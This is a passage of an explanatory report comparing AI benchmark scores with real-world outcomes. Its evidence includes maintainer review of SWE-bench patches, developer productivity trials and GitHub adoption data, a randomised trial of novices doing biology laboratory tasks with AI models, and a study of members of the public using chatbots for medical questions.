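The adjustment is uncertain because it divides by the maintainers' acceptance rate for human patches, which was 68% in a sample of 47. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by .68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good ones, q, would satisfy .34 = .68q + .10(1 − q), which makes q about 41% instead of 50%. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would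 have raised the baseline and made the models' adjusted rates too low.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the style problems. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The patches came from test runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation, and predate a major upgrade of its harness in February 2026 that raised scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The gap therefore applies to these models as Epoch ran them, and may be smaller for a newer model in a better harness.

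METR also converted the results into time horizons, the measure it used for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last on the maintainers' decisions, mostly because its code was less tidy. If such reversals were common, the benchmark would be a poor guide to which model to use, as well as overstating what all of them can do. Five models are too few to tell. The rank correlation between the two columns is .46, with an interval from roughly −.7 to .95. METR considers only the overall gap robust. It found that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test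 scores (standard error 5.5), but the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when it included only models that were the best available at their release.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

A patch can save a developer time even if a maintainer would reject it, as long as it is quick to fix, but checking it can take time even when it passes every test. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured the time directly. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

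Trials at companies had the opposite result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks (standard error 10.3 points), which means about 21% less time per task if they worked the same hours. Less experienced developers gained more, which may explain part of the disagreement, since Becker and colleagues studied people who knew their projects well. The tools also differed, and developers can complete more tasks by doing smaller ones.

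METR (2026) tried to update the first trial from August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

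Withholding tasks that AI speeds up lowers the trial's estimate of the time saved. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17% of the developer's time, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

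This problem gets worse as a tool becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR suggests running shorter, better-paid experiments or giving every developer the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Code written and software released

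Observational studies avoid this problem because nobody has to give up a tool. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured coding activity by counting commits, the bundles of changes that developers save as they work. It also counted the projects each developer worked on and the releases, or versions published for people to use, as outcomes closer to finished software.

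They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The effects of the first two kinds of tool, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, show the same decline:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
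|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would make any tool look productive. As a negative control, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. Commits jumped after developers adopted either tool, but the increase didn't last for GitHub Pro and settled at 23% for Docker. Docker may really help developers, so 23% is probably an upper limit on this bias in commits. The effect of interactive agents is far larger.

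They explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with an unchanged amount of human effort. If a tool multiplies output at one stage by G, it multiplies output at the next stage by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula's constants were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so G starts at 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 for files changed, 1.30 for commits and, three stages later, 1.09 for releases, which is close to the measured 10% increase in releases. However large G is, output at the next stage can't rise by more than 59%, because someone still has to review the code and decide what to do with it.

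That limit isn't fixed. Demirer and colleagues measured much larger effects of interactive agents on files, commits and pull requests than the model predicts with the same constants, probably because agents also do some of the later work. As tools take over more stages, coding activity may become a better proxy for releases.

The estimates for releases are the weakest in the study. They exclude most developers because most had no releases in the weeks before adoption. They also vary by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to almost nothing for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Releases are also only an intermediate outcome. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four stores they examined. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find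 them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people worry that AI models could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. By mid-2025, the leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help novices in a laboratory.

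Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

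The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with models (0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

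When asked to grow cells, 69% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of people with only the internet. Without the control group, the 69% might have looked like proof that AI can teach a novice a difficult laboratory skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people completed the core tasks. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

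The trial contradicts those forecasts when they are expressed as a difference, but not when they are expressed as a ratio. The forecast difference was 15 percentage points, and the trial's interval for the difference runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. The forecast ratio was 27/12, or 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models didn't enable a large share of novices to finish this work in eight weeks, but they could still have doubled a small chance of success, and that possibility matters when assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe.

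### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, gives a clear example of a model that does well alone but badly with users. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the possibly relevant medical conditions. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to choose a response and name the conditions. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

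When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs (1.45 to 2.13).

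The transcripts show where the conversations went wrong:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Users often left out symptoms, which helps to explain the fall between the two columns. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many users then failed to recognise the right suggestion. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%.

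Bean and colleagues also tested whether a benchmark would have revealed the problem. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a developer couldn't predict those results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

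Developers sometimes replace human testers with a second model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the best response in 57.3%. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

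The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, if simulated patients were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the best response in one scenario than in another, real users were about 3 points more likely to do so. For naming conditions, simulated results had no detectable relationship with real ones. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a better simulation might still be useful. But a developer would have to validate it against real people before relying on it.

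The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Researchers repeating the study could also ask other doctors the same questions. If those doctors chose the agreed response only 70% of the time, for example, the models' 56.3% would look much better than it does compared with a perfect score.

### Objections to trials with people

Trials are slow, so their results describe old models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025. A company deciding this month whether to release a model can't wait a year for a trial, so it has good reason to use benchmarks. But the old results are still relevant. The medical models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could add only about 5 percentage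 points. A newer model would have to help mainly by asking better questions and making its best suggestion clearer, and exam questions don't measure either skill.

Another objection is that inexperienced users get less out of a model than it can provide. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the people with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, though the interval for that comparison was wide. Ordinary people are the right participants in a study of medical advice for the public, but a study of what a determined attacker could do needs people who have practised with the models for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

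Small trials can also miss a real benefit. A result that isn't statistically significant counts against a benchmark only if its confidence interval excludes the effect the benchmark led people to expect. Researchers therefore need to state that effect before the trial, both as a ratio and as a difference, because the laboratory trial excluded the expected effect on one of these scales but not the other.

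### When a score and an outcome disagree

If the trial was large enough and its results still disagree with the benchmark scores, the benchmark may still measure what its developer says it measures. The medical models did have the knowledge that exam questions test, but the further claim that a model with this knowledge would help patients failed. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified may be a fair test of whether a model can make automated tests pass, and a developer who needs only that can still use it.

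A benchmark that overstates results can still be useful for choosing between models if models with higher scores usually give better results. For example, if every model's users succeeded half as often as its score suggested, the benchmark would still rank the models correctly. None of these studies can test this well, because METR compared only five models, Bean and colleagues compared only three, and participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between models. A proper test would need many more models, each with its own group of users, which is expensive. Software is probably the best place to start, because reviewing patches is much cheaper per model than training novices in a laboratory.

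Measuring the stages between the score and the outcome can show what to fix. If users leave out symptoms, the developer can train the model to ask about them, then check how often the model mentions the right condition in conversation. If people write far more code but release little more software, faster code review may help more than a better coding model.

The outcome measure may also be unreliable. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, although their own projects had already accepted all of them. If they had rejected human patches as often as the models' patches, METR would have had more reason to doubt the maintainers' judgement than the benchmark.
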